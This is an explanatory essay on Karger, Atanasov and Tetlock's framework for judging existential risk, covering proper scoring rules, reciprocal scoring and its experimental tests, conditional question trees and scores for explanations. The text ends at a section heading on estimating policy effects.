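# Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's framework for improving judgments of existential risk

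## Why ordinary forecasting tournaments struggle with existential risk

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as an all-out nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. To decide which of these risks to work on first, people who want to reduce them need some idea of how likely each one is. They have to rely on judgment, because there is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a way to collect and test such judgments. It starts from the forecasting tournament, a contest in which people give numerical probabilities for stated events and are scored for accuracy. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Pavel Atanasov works at the research company Pytho, and Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University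 of Pennsylvania who had run the best-known earlier tournaments.

Members of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, paid for the work. According to *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*, the charity's staff assessed the proposal in November 2020 and saw large potential benefits but a high chance that it would produce no usable tools. They kept recommending it after the paper appeared, partly because they had come to believe the methods could help with decisions only months ahead. Karger and colleagues posted the paper on SSRN, a repository for working papers, on 6 January 2022 and revised it later that month. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as Technical Report 2022-1, dated 18 March 2022. The paper is a research plan with no new experiments, and Karger and colleagues call their estimates of its benefits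 guesswork.

### Tournaments and superforecasters

Tournament organizers insist on numbers because words make it too easy for forecasters to explain away their errors. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014), "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, and forecasters who seem to have been wrong can always claim that the event nearly happened or is still coming. Vague wording can also mislead decision-makers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. The US joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean better odds.

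In 2005 Tetlock published a study of about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who had trouble beating even simple statistical models. The experts took part anonymously and had nothing to win. IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, then sponsored a true competition from 2011 to 2015, in which five university teams forecast the answers to questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, won every year and gathered more than a million forecasts on over 500 events. By 2014, Tetlock and colleagues had reported that the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 in 86.2% of daily forecasts.

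Each year the project selected the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them to work together in elite teams. Some experts whom the project consulted expected their accuracy to fall back toward the average, as it does when people have won by luck. Instead, they stayed accurate year after year across hundreds of questions, which is good evidence of skill at answering short-run questions with clear answers.

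### Why a score needs an outcome

The IARPA tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome, counting what happened as 1 and what did not as 0. Mellers and colleagues illustrate it with a forecaster who gave Syria's president Bashar al-Assad a 60% chance of staying in power to the end of 2016 and a 40% chance of being ousted. If Assad stayed, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32; if not, it is 0.72, which is worse. (Their chapter prints half of each figure, apparently by mistake.) The forecast could not be scored until the end of 2016, when the outcome was known.

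For a yes-or-no question the Brier score reduces to a single term. Karger and colleagues set it beside a logarithmic alternative, with *f* standing for the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Brier score = 2(1 − *f*)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Logarithmic score = ln(*f*), from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. If someone believes an event has probability *p* and reports *q*, their expected Brier penalty is 2*p*(1 − *q*)² + 2(1 − *p*)*q*². The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 4(*q* − *p*), so the expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p* and grows as *q* moves away in either direction. The expected logarithmic score, *p* ln(*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), is likewise highest when *q* equals *p*.

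The two rules part company when probabilities are small. Suppose that three forecasters give an event 1%, 0.1% and zero:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.960 | −4.61 | 0.0002 | −0.010 |
| 0.1% | 1.996 | −6.91 | 0.000002 | −0.001 |
| 0% | 2 | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the event happens. The first forecaster thought it ten times as likely as the second did, but gets almost no credit for this under the Brier rule. Their logarithmic scores differ by 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten. Karger and colleagues prefer logarithmic scoring for existential risk for that reason, and also because of how it penalizes a forecaster who calls something impossible and turns out wrong. The forecaster can make up for a Brier penalty of 2 over later questions,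 but can't make up for a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

Earthquake researchers have faced the same difficulty. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that, on average, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above any forecast more than twice the true probability. If a quake has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero scores better on average than a forecast of 1 in 400. Averaging over many questions can also completely hide skill at rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate, using a Brier score on half the scale above. A forecaster who predicts every rare-event question perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips averages 0.125. One with no skill on the rare events but modest skill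 on the coin flips averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

The same paper shows that logarithmic scoring has its own weakness, since forecasters can gain by moving extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1 if organizers sometimes record the wrong outcome. Logarithmic scoring also separates the first two forecasters in the table clearly only when the event occurs. When it does not, the one who said 0.1% scores better by less than a hundredth of a point, whatever the true risk was. Such differences would become informative over several hundred questions about rare but survivable events, but extinction allows only one trial, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

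People also handle tiny probabilities poorly. They tend to overweight them when a question draws attention to them and to ignore them otherwise. Karger and colleagues therefore pair the logarithmic scoring rule with two changes to the questions. Forecasters would name the outcome that matches a given probability, such as the death toll that is only 1% or 0.1% likely. They would also split remote events into chains of less remote ones, using branching diagrams called conditional trees.

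### Rigor against relevance

Tournament organizers face what Karger and colleagues call the trade-off between rigor and relevance. They can settle and score a question about whether two navies will exchange fire this year, but its bearing on human survival is debatable. Critics had already called the early tournaments games of trivial pursuit. A question about whether a pandemic will wipe out humanity by 2100 is clearly relevant, but the answer will come too late to guide anyone.

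Forecasters who wait twenty years for feedback cannot learn from it, and organizers cannot use it to find out who is good at twenty-year forecasts. The delay may also make forecasters careless. In Tetlock's 2005 study, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", experts attached to one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts in their own field. Tetlock's explanation was that distant feedback left them free to follow their theory, but the study did not isolate the cause.

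Since 2022, rigorous short-run forecasts have become much easier to produce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of short-run questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human baseline dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, used a more recent comparison and also found a near tie, with ten professional forecasters ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935). According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, it is still hard to forecast what would follow if some condition held, what a policy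 would cause, and how fast AI itself will advance. Setting priorities among existential risks requires answers to these kinds of questions, so having many good short-run forecasts eases the relevance problem only a little.

Karger and colleagues propose two ways to combine rigor with relevance. The first is to ask clusters of early-warning questions that resolve soon, each strongly linked to the long-run outcome but only weakly to the others, so that they don't duplicate each other. The second is to score long-run questions differently. They call accuracy against real events the "gold standard" and propose to supplement it with "silver-standard" intersubjective metrics, which measure how well a forecaster predicts other people's judgments. Their preferred version is reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters on separate teams try to predict the other team's median forecast. The result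 is available within days, even for a question about 2100. Their central thesis is that such metrics, if well built, can complement objective ones and improve high-stakes policy debates faster than would otherwise be possible.

The authors concede that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting outcomes, and they would trust an intersubjective metric only where it shows statistical value on three counts:

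- It reduces noise, meaning erratic swings in estimates over time or random scatter among them at any one time.
- It reduces bias, meaning systematic error in one direction.
- It improves the prediction of objective indicators.

A panel can agree closely and steadily on a wrong number, so low noise doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. Bias is hard to measure without an independent estimate of the truth. The strongest test is whether forecasts predict objective indicators, but researchers can apply it only over periods short enough for the indicators to resolve. Trusting a silver-standard forecast for 2100 therefore means assuming that what works over two or three years also works over eighty.

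### The ten challenges

The paper describes ten challenges. The first four are balancing rigor with relevance, finding informative questions, getting explanations as well as numbers, and turning both into advice that policy-makers can use. Organizers must also recruit a good mix of generalists and specialists, keep them motivated through a long and tedious exercise, and choose suitable scoring rules and ways of asking for probabilities. Participants need practice, especially with probabilities below 1%, and outside benchmarks such as prediction markets to keep them from becoming insular. The last challenge is information hazards, which are findings that could help people who want to cause a catastrophe. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock take a middle position between free inquiry and a precautionary veto on any research that someone might conceivably misuse. They would slow down where leading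 scientists warn of danger, as scientists had already done over engineered pandemics, and otherwise continue.

### Should underestimates cost more?

Humanity wastes money if it prepares for a catastrophe that never comes, but it may lose everything if it fails to prepare for one that does. Some scholars therefore conclude that tournaments on existential risk should penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Others reply that such a scoring rule would be improper, meaning that forecasters could expect a better score by reporting probabilities they don't believe, and that the field would lose its scientific credibility.

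Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock fear that skewed scoring rules would distort forecasts. For example, if the Brier penalty is multiplied by ten whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the risk is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 9.2%. A policy-maker who knows about the multiplier can work back to 1%, so the skew achieves nothing, while one who doesn't know receives a number that the forecaster doesn't believe.

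Karger and colleagues favor proper scoring rules. They think values should enter after the tournament has produced unbiased forecasts and before policy-makers set priorities. An official can accept an honest forecast of 1% and still decide that a 1% chance of losing a billion lives justifies enormous expense. If officials ignore probabilities below some threshold, researchers should educate them rather than alter the forecasts. Karger and colleagues call proper rules a "methodological firewall between accuracy and advocacy objectives" and add that altered rules would confuse and exasperate forecasters.

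That reply seems right about where values belong. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock are less convincing when they turn the dispute into a testable prediction. They expect people who see existential threats as imminent to overestimate the risks, insist that their high numbers are sincere, and favor skewed scoring. But people who sincerely believed the risks were high would also give high numbers and insist they meant them, so finding this behavior would not show that anyone was exaggerating.

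Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's remark that proper rules treat underestimates and overestimates symmetrically is true of the Brier score when errors are measured in percentage points, but not of the logarithmic rule they recommend. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes 1% loses 0.014 in expectation by reporting 0.1%, but 0.003 by reporting 1.9%, an error of the same size in the other direction. Serafini and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a reason to choose the logarithmic score when overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an earthquake alarm. The asymmetry reverses when errors are measured as ratios, since reporting ten times too much (10%) loses 0.071, about five times the loss from reporting ten times too little. Organizers who worry about complacency therefore have some choice among proper rules, and an honest report has the best expected score under any of them.

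## How reciprocal scoring works and how well it has been tested

In reciprocal scoring, organizers randomly assign skilled forecasters to separate teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the prediction's distance from that median. If the other team's median for some risk is 1%, a forecaster who predicted 3% has four times the penalty of one who predicted 2%. In their 2022 framework, Karger and colleagues propose using this alongside ordinary scoring, which they call shadowing. Forecasters would answer each long-run question twice, once about what will happen and once about what the other team will predict.

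Reciprocal scoring goes back to Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. It also draws on the more recent methods of peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum. Peer prediction scores a person's report by how well it predicts someone else's, while Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's. All of these methods have to give people a reason to look for the truth rather than settle on the same easy answer.

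### Anna, Bob and Charlie

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with a game. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, without knowing the others' forecasts. Each can submit 0 with almost no effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a large prize if all three forecasts match and nothing otherwise.

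An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If all three forecasters submit 0, anyone who switches alone loses the prize, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true if all three submit 100 million or all three submit 500 million. The organizers can't tell whether the forecast they agree on is accurate, because the organizers don't know the answer.

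To rule out the low-effort equilibria, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the game does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone believes people who work hard will arrive at the same number. A forecast of 0 or 100 million can then no longer match Anna's, and they conclude that high effort is the only pure equilibrium left.

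This claim is slightly too strong. All three forecasts must match for anyone to win the prize, so if Bob expects Charlie to submit 0, he sees no way to win and has no reason to start modeling. Charlie can reason the same way about Bob. The assumptions do imply that high effort is the only equilibrium in which anyone wins the prize, and that may be enough to make people choose it.

A bigger problem arises in large groups. Karger and colleagues argue that a single hard worker like Anna would be enough among millions of forecasters, but this depends on the rule that everyone must match. In a real tournament, they would instead pay forecasters by their distance from a median, which one hard worker barely moves. If nearly everyone on both teams submits 0, both medians are 0 and nearly everyone collects the full prize. A real tournament therefore needs many hard workers, or forecasters who care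 about the truth for its own sake.

### When honesty pays

The authors' formal model includes forecasters who care about the truth. Let θ be the true value, *f* a forecaster's report, *f̄* the average report of the others, and *e* the effort that the forecaster puts in. The forecaster's utility is

U = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right, π is the size of the prize for matching the others, and C(*e*) is the cost of effort. More effort gives the forecaster a more precise private signal of θ. The best report is a weighted average:

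*f* = [α/(α + π)] × (own best estimate of θ) + [π/(α + π)] × (expected average of the others)

If forecasters expect the others to be honest and unbiased, their best guess of the others' average is their own estimate, so they report what they believe. Organizers can also improve accuracy by offering larger prizes, which lead forecasters to work harder.

The result changes if forecasters expect the others to be wrong. If α = 1 and π = 3, someone who believes a risk has a 5% probability but expects the median forecast to be 1% does best by reporting 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. If the organizers triple the prize to get more effort, the best report falls to 1.4%. Bigger prizes therefore move dissenters' reports closer to the median they expect.

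Suppose now that everyone privately believes the risk is 5% but wrongly expects the others to report 1%. They all report 2%, and the organizers see perfect agreement. Repeated feedback would help. After seeing a median of 2%, everyone would report 2.75% in the next round, and the gap between their reports and their beliefs would shrink by a quarter each round. But the reports would climb only to 5%. If the true risk is 10%, forecasters who all believe 5% can keep earning perfect scores. The model excludes this case by assuming that each person's signal is unbiased and that their errors are independent.

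The model also assumes that forecasters have no shared starting point, which is unrealistic for a subject with a few famous published estimates. Suppose everyone starts from a published figure of 1%, and one forecaster finds evidence that points to 9%. She gives the two equal weight and believes 5%. She expects the other team's evidence to average 5%, but they will also blend it with the published 1%, so she expects honest reports of about 3%. If she is paid only for matching, she should report 3%. The others have the same incentive to move their reports toward 1%, which lowers her best report to 2%, then 1.5%, and eventually to 1%, at which point the reports no longer reflect anyone's evidence. With α = 1 and π = 3, her report settles at 2.6%, about half of what she believes.

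In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) call this hedging toward a common prior. They cite earlier theory showing that simple payments for agreement elicit only what everybody already knows.

### Four threats and their remedies

Karger and colleagues expect forecasters to depart from honest, careful forecasting in four ways. One is that people who expect the other team to be biased may copy that bias. They propose using superforecasters, whose records give each team a reason to expect good judgment from the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an early outside assessment from 2021, adds that the forecasters must know that everyone else knows how good they are. If the tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will correctly predict poor answers and submit those.

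Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also cite the use of superforecasters as their main reply to the objection that reciprocal scoring doesn't penalize errors that forecasters share. They point out that superforecasters were well calibrated on a broad range of questions, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. This is a good reply for questions about next year but a weaker one for extinction by 2100, because nobody has a record on such questions. Prediction markets have a safeguard against shared error because a trader who thinks the crowd is wrong can eventually profit from being right, whereas a lone dissenter under reciprocal scoring loses money whatever happens.

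Forecasters may also ignore private information. Someone who has read an important article in an uncommon language has no reason to use it if the other team won't find it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

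That calculation depends heavily on the 10% chance. If each person's chance of finding the article is 1%, all 50 miss it about 60% of the time. Someone who does find it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. Lehmann (2024) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* and also warns that reciprocal scoring may discourage experts from sharing what only they know.

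Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest discouraging laziness by recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring regular contributions to team discussions, and holding contests within each team for the best written reasoning. They would discourage collusion by keeping team membership anonymous, monitoring forecasters' reasoning, and scoring people against several teams or against randomly chosen individuals.

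Collusion has occurred in practice. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid better than honest ones, and were less truthful than a control group on fixed pay. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no work, which favored the control group. Large anonymous teams would find it harder to coordinate, although Lehmann suspects that skilled forecasters may also be better at colluding.

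### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the incentives on 1,284 people recruited through the survey website Prolific. They excluded another 195 under rules registered in advance, for example for failing attention checks. The participants answered ten questions about 30 June, less than four weeks away, such as the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. For each quantity they gave a best guess, which they thought the answer was equally likely to fall above or below, and four other values marking out a range.

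The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the same prizes would go to the five people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, five people chosen at random would win. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations, with the control group's average set at zero. Lower numbers are better. The control group's median is negative because a few very bad forecasters raised the group's average.

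| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error of all five values | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The main measure was the accuracy of best guesses. The difference between reciprocal and Brier scoring on this measure could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), while the reciprocal group clearly beat the controls (p = 0.001). The second result is less secure when comparing averages, because the reciprocal group's average error was 0.12 standard deviations below the controls', only about 1.75 standard errors. But the researchers had chosen in advance to use a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to a few extreme forecasts.

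The reciprocal group did worse than the Brier group when the researchers scored all five values together (p = 0.03), but this result is hard to interpret. They added up the squared distances between each of the five values and the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times. This penalizes forecasters for expressing uncertainty through wider ranges, and the reciprocal group's typical ranges were wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions.

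A more serious limitation is that the participants were predicting a separate panel rather than each other. The researchers told participants that the panel was exceptionally good at forecasting and that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. The panel competed for prizes based on real outcomes, although the instructions said that superforecasters would be scored against one another.

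Lehmann therefore considers the experiment closer to a test of proxy scoring, which scores people against a combined forecast that stands in for the truth. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues had already found in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) that this method was competitive with ordinary scoring on data from a geopolitical tournament when there were few questions. The 2021 experiment is good evidence that people will work about as hard to match respected forecasters as to predict actual outcomes, but it does not show what two elite teams do when they have only each other to predict.

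The prizes also didn't fit the theory well. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual guarantees of honesty assume people value every extra point equally, which they don't when only the top five win anything. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, write that prizes for the top few give forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities. Both scored groups in the experiment faced the same kind of prize, so the comparison between them is still fair.

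### A trial on COVID-19 policies

In the second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams predict each other's forecasts. Each team had about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, they forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and then how many deaths there would be if the country immediately adopted each of 13 policies, all else equal. Eleven were single measures, such as a mask mandate, and two were bundles. Each policy's estimated effect was the difference between the forecast with that policy and the baseline forecast.

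The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their median estimates for 2020. They agreed less about the less likely outcomes, with correlations of 0.60 at the 25th percentile and 0.74 at the 75th. The forecasters expected a bundle of mask mandates, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths in 2020, about 48,000. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to prevent none that year.

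Agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, since both could read the same epidemiological models and news reports. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about later research, noting that the forecasters could have matched the best available paper by finding it and repeating its results. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later studies, some of which also found little benefit from contact tracing or from banning only large gatherings. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later analyses found weak evidence for such orders. Because the studies defined the policies differently, the comparison is weak evidence of whether the ranking was accurate.

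The baseline forecasts were easier to check, and they were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and at least half of the forecasters put the chance of more than 300,000 deaths at 5% or less. By 29 September 2021 the count had reached almost 317,000. Reciprocal scoring did not penalize forecasters for sharing this underestimate. The study had no comparison group scored on real outcomes, so it can't show whether ordinary scoring would have produced better forecasts.

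Nineteen of the forecasters also completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of 15%. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate". Four had expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked. Karger and colleagues call the departures minimal, but more than a third of respondents reported them, and these were the experienced forecasters whose presence was supposed to prevent them.

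The longest forecasts in either study reached about 17 months ahead. Neither study tested whether reciprocal scoring improves forecasts for 2050 or 2100, or whether people who are good at predicting another team's long-run forecasts are also good at predicting the long run. Both studies asked about quantities with plentiful data, such as case counts and oil prices, where careful people can expect others to reach similar answers. In their 2022 framework, Karger and colleagues would give substantial weight to intersubjective forecasts of four to ten years, but they advise policy-makers to be wary of very long-run forecasts, whatever the scoring method.

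### Later theory and evidence

Srinivasan and colleagues try to remove the incentive to hedge by changing whom forecasters have to match. In their design, people forecast one after another, and each can see all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the process has a fixed chance of stopping. Once it stops, everyone except the last few people is paid for how much their forecast improved on the previous one, measured against the final forecast as a proxy for the truth. The last few receive a flat fee. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so their forecast is a better proxy than that of a separate team working in parallel.

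Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in this design under strong assumptions. Forecasters must be fully rational, share a common prior, and have evidence that is independent given the outcome. The last condition rules out the shared errors that matter most for existential risk. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, relaxes the common-prior assumption. It proves that honesty can be approximately the best policy among people or systems with different priors if the pool is large and representative, because nobody can then tailor a lie to a particular judge.

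Experimental work has made less progress. In a 2025 update of the review, Lehmann calls the evidence for all these methods sparse and weak and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The review discusses only the two 2021 tests of reciprocal scoring. The most relevant newer result comes from a 2025 study of low-probability events by Atanasov and colleagues. Proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking people, by about as much as Brier scoring did.

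Lehmann also describes an experiment that measured effort directly. Participants tried to identify which of two boxes of colored marbles was the "true" one, and they could draw extra marbles from it by doing unpaid tasks. People whose pay depended on other participants' answers did more of these tasks than people with no incentive, but fewer than people who were paid for being right. Paying people for agreement therefore seems to motivate them to look for evidence, though less strongly than paying them for accuracy.

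Researchers can test such scores on many more questions by using AI forecasters. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* scores each language model against a combined forecast from other models, adjusted to be further from 50%. These instant scores correlate strongly with the models' later scores on real outcomes. This supports using other forecasters' judgments to identify skill early, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months.

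## Choosing questions, explanations and policies

Accurate forecasts are of little use to a policy-maker if they answer the wrong questions. Karger and colleagues therefore want to extend reciprocal scoring beyond forecasts by having teams predict each other's judgments about which questions are worth asking, which explanations help, and which policies would reduce a risk most.

### Conditional trees

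A conditional tree starts from a distant outcome, such as nuclear war, and works back to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Forecasters estimate the chance of each early event, and then the chance of later events if the early one does or doesn't happen. It should be clear within a few years whether the first events have happened, even if the final outcome is decades away.

Karger and colleagues give an invented example of a question tree about AI. The first question is whether an AI system will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%. If it doesn't, the chance is 10%. Across the four ends of the tree, the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%. The first question in a second tree is whether the Red Sox will win the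 2030 World Series. The chance of fast growth is 15% either way, so knowing the baseball result would not change the forecast.

The Evidence Ratio puts a number on this difference. If A is the early event and X the later one, then

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation)

The numerator is the gap between the forecasters' average estimates on the two branches. The standard deviations measure how much forecasters disagree within each branch, and ε is a small constant. If the standard deviation is 0.10 on both branches, the ratio is about (0.45 − 0.10)/0.10 = 3.5 for the AI question and near zero for the Red Sox question.

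Each team would try to build the tree with the highest ratio, using estimates from a panel of superforecasters. A second team would then try to predict the forecasts at each point on the tree. Before starting, the teams would practice on games such as Battleship, where researchers can compare a player's questions with the best possible ones.

The ratio does not depend on how likely the early event is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise most people's estimates of nuclear extinction, so it could have a high ratio. But Karger and colleagues suggest a probability below 1 in 100,000, and forecasters will learn almost nothing from a question that almost certainly resolves "no". They advise teams to look for events that are informative and reasonably likely, but the formula doesn't reward teams for doing so.

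Averaging can also hide a good question. Suppose half of the forecasters put the risk from AI at 20% if one company pulls far ahead of its rivals and 10% if none does, while the other half give the reverse figures. The average is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero, even though every forecaster's estimate depends on the answer.

For very small risks, the result also depends on the choice of ε. If the average forecasts are 1% and 0.1%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point on each branch, the ratio is 1.8 when ε is 0 and 0.6 when ε is 0.01.

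### A test on AI risk

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried the method on the risk that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their estimate of the risk, usually one event for each of three dates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Anyone whose idea led to one of the most valuable questions would win $1,000.

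Instead of the Evidence Ratio, they used a measure called value of information:

Value = P(A) × D(A) + P(not A) × D(not A)

D(A) is the distance between a forecaster's current belief about extinction and the belief they would hold if A happened. McCaslin and colleagues measure it with Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another. They then divide the question's value by the highest value any question could have for that forecaster. A score of 5% means the forecaster expects the answer to remove 5% of their uncertainty about extinction.

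For example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and would raise it to 3% after an event that is 20% likely. To be consistent, they must lower it to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen. The question of whether the event will happen then scores about 6.9%.

A question about an attack on Tokyo scores low on this measure, because the measure weights each change of mind by its probability. The measure also captures the value of the question about a leading AI company, because the researchers calculate a score for each person before averaging. It does not depend on whether forecasters agree with each other. McCaslin and colleagues use a separate measure of how much an answer would narrow the disagreement between two people.

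Eight superforecasters, all skeptical of AI risk, spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers chose 13 questions for a more careful survey, partly based on these quick judgments. They compared these 13 with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

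The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was about AI killing more than a million people by 2050 and the world failing to respond effectively. The second, at 3.55%, was about AI systems cutting off many people's access to money, voting, travel or the internet by 2030. The best of the popular questions scored 0.28%.

One person's answers largely determined each of the top two scores. For the 2030 question, this person thought the event only 0.5% likely but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That gave the question a score of 25% for them, while the other seven people's scores averaged about 0.5%. The general result doesn't depend on this person's answer. Without that question, the tree questions for 2030 still averaged about seven times the score of the popular ones.

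The comparison favored the trees in other ways too. The researchers had already discarded most of the tree questions, partly on the advice of the superforecasters who later scored the rest. They chose the popular questions by how many people had answered them, and nobody had written those questions as clues to human extinction, so it would have been surprising if the tree questions had lost. The study gives stronger evidence that popular questions are poor guides to extinction risk than that trees are the best way to find good questions.

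The scores were also unstable. In the quick round, every superforecaster who rated a question about revenue from AI gave it a value of zero, but in the careful survey it ranked second among the 2030 questions. Many forecasters at first gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their overall estimates. More fundamentally, the scores measure only how much people expect to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the forecasters again when the first questions resolve in 2030, to see whether they update as they predicted.

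They also surveyed 11 experts who were more worried about AI, each of whom rated only some of the questions. Among these experts, questions resolving by 2030 scored an average of 0.63%, against 5.9% for those resolving later (p = 0.043). The question they rated highest asked whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both highly capable and well aligned, meaning it reliably does what its developers intend. It scored 14.7% among the experts and 0.37% among the superforecasters. So even after a long search for good early-warning questions, the experts expected the answers available by 2030 to settle very little.

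### Explanations that improve forecasts

A probability on its own persuades few people, so Karger and colleagues also propose a contest in explaining. Each team would give the other its best explanations, and the readers could then revise their forecasts. An explanation scores well if its readers become more accurate:

Persuasiveness = average of [(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)²]

Here *p* is a reader's forecast before seeing the explanation, Δ is the change in the forecast afterward, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an explanation moves a reader from 30% to 50%. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the explanation scores 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25, and the explanation scores −0.16. On average, the explanation has a positive score only if the true probability is above 40%, halfway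 between the reader's two forecasts. A team that exaggerates climate risks to win support for a carbon tax should therefore lose points over many questions. Karger and colleagues also allow a logarithmic version of the formula, which suits rare events better.

Researchers can't calculate this score until they know the outcome. For extinction by 2100, they can quickly find out whether an explanation changed anyone's mind, but not whether it should have. They can test explanations only on the early events in a tree, and would have to assume that people who explain those events well also understand what the events lead to. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even a resolved question is an imperfect test, since people can be right for the wrong reasons, or wrong about one event despite having a good theory.

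### Estimating what a policy would do

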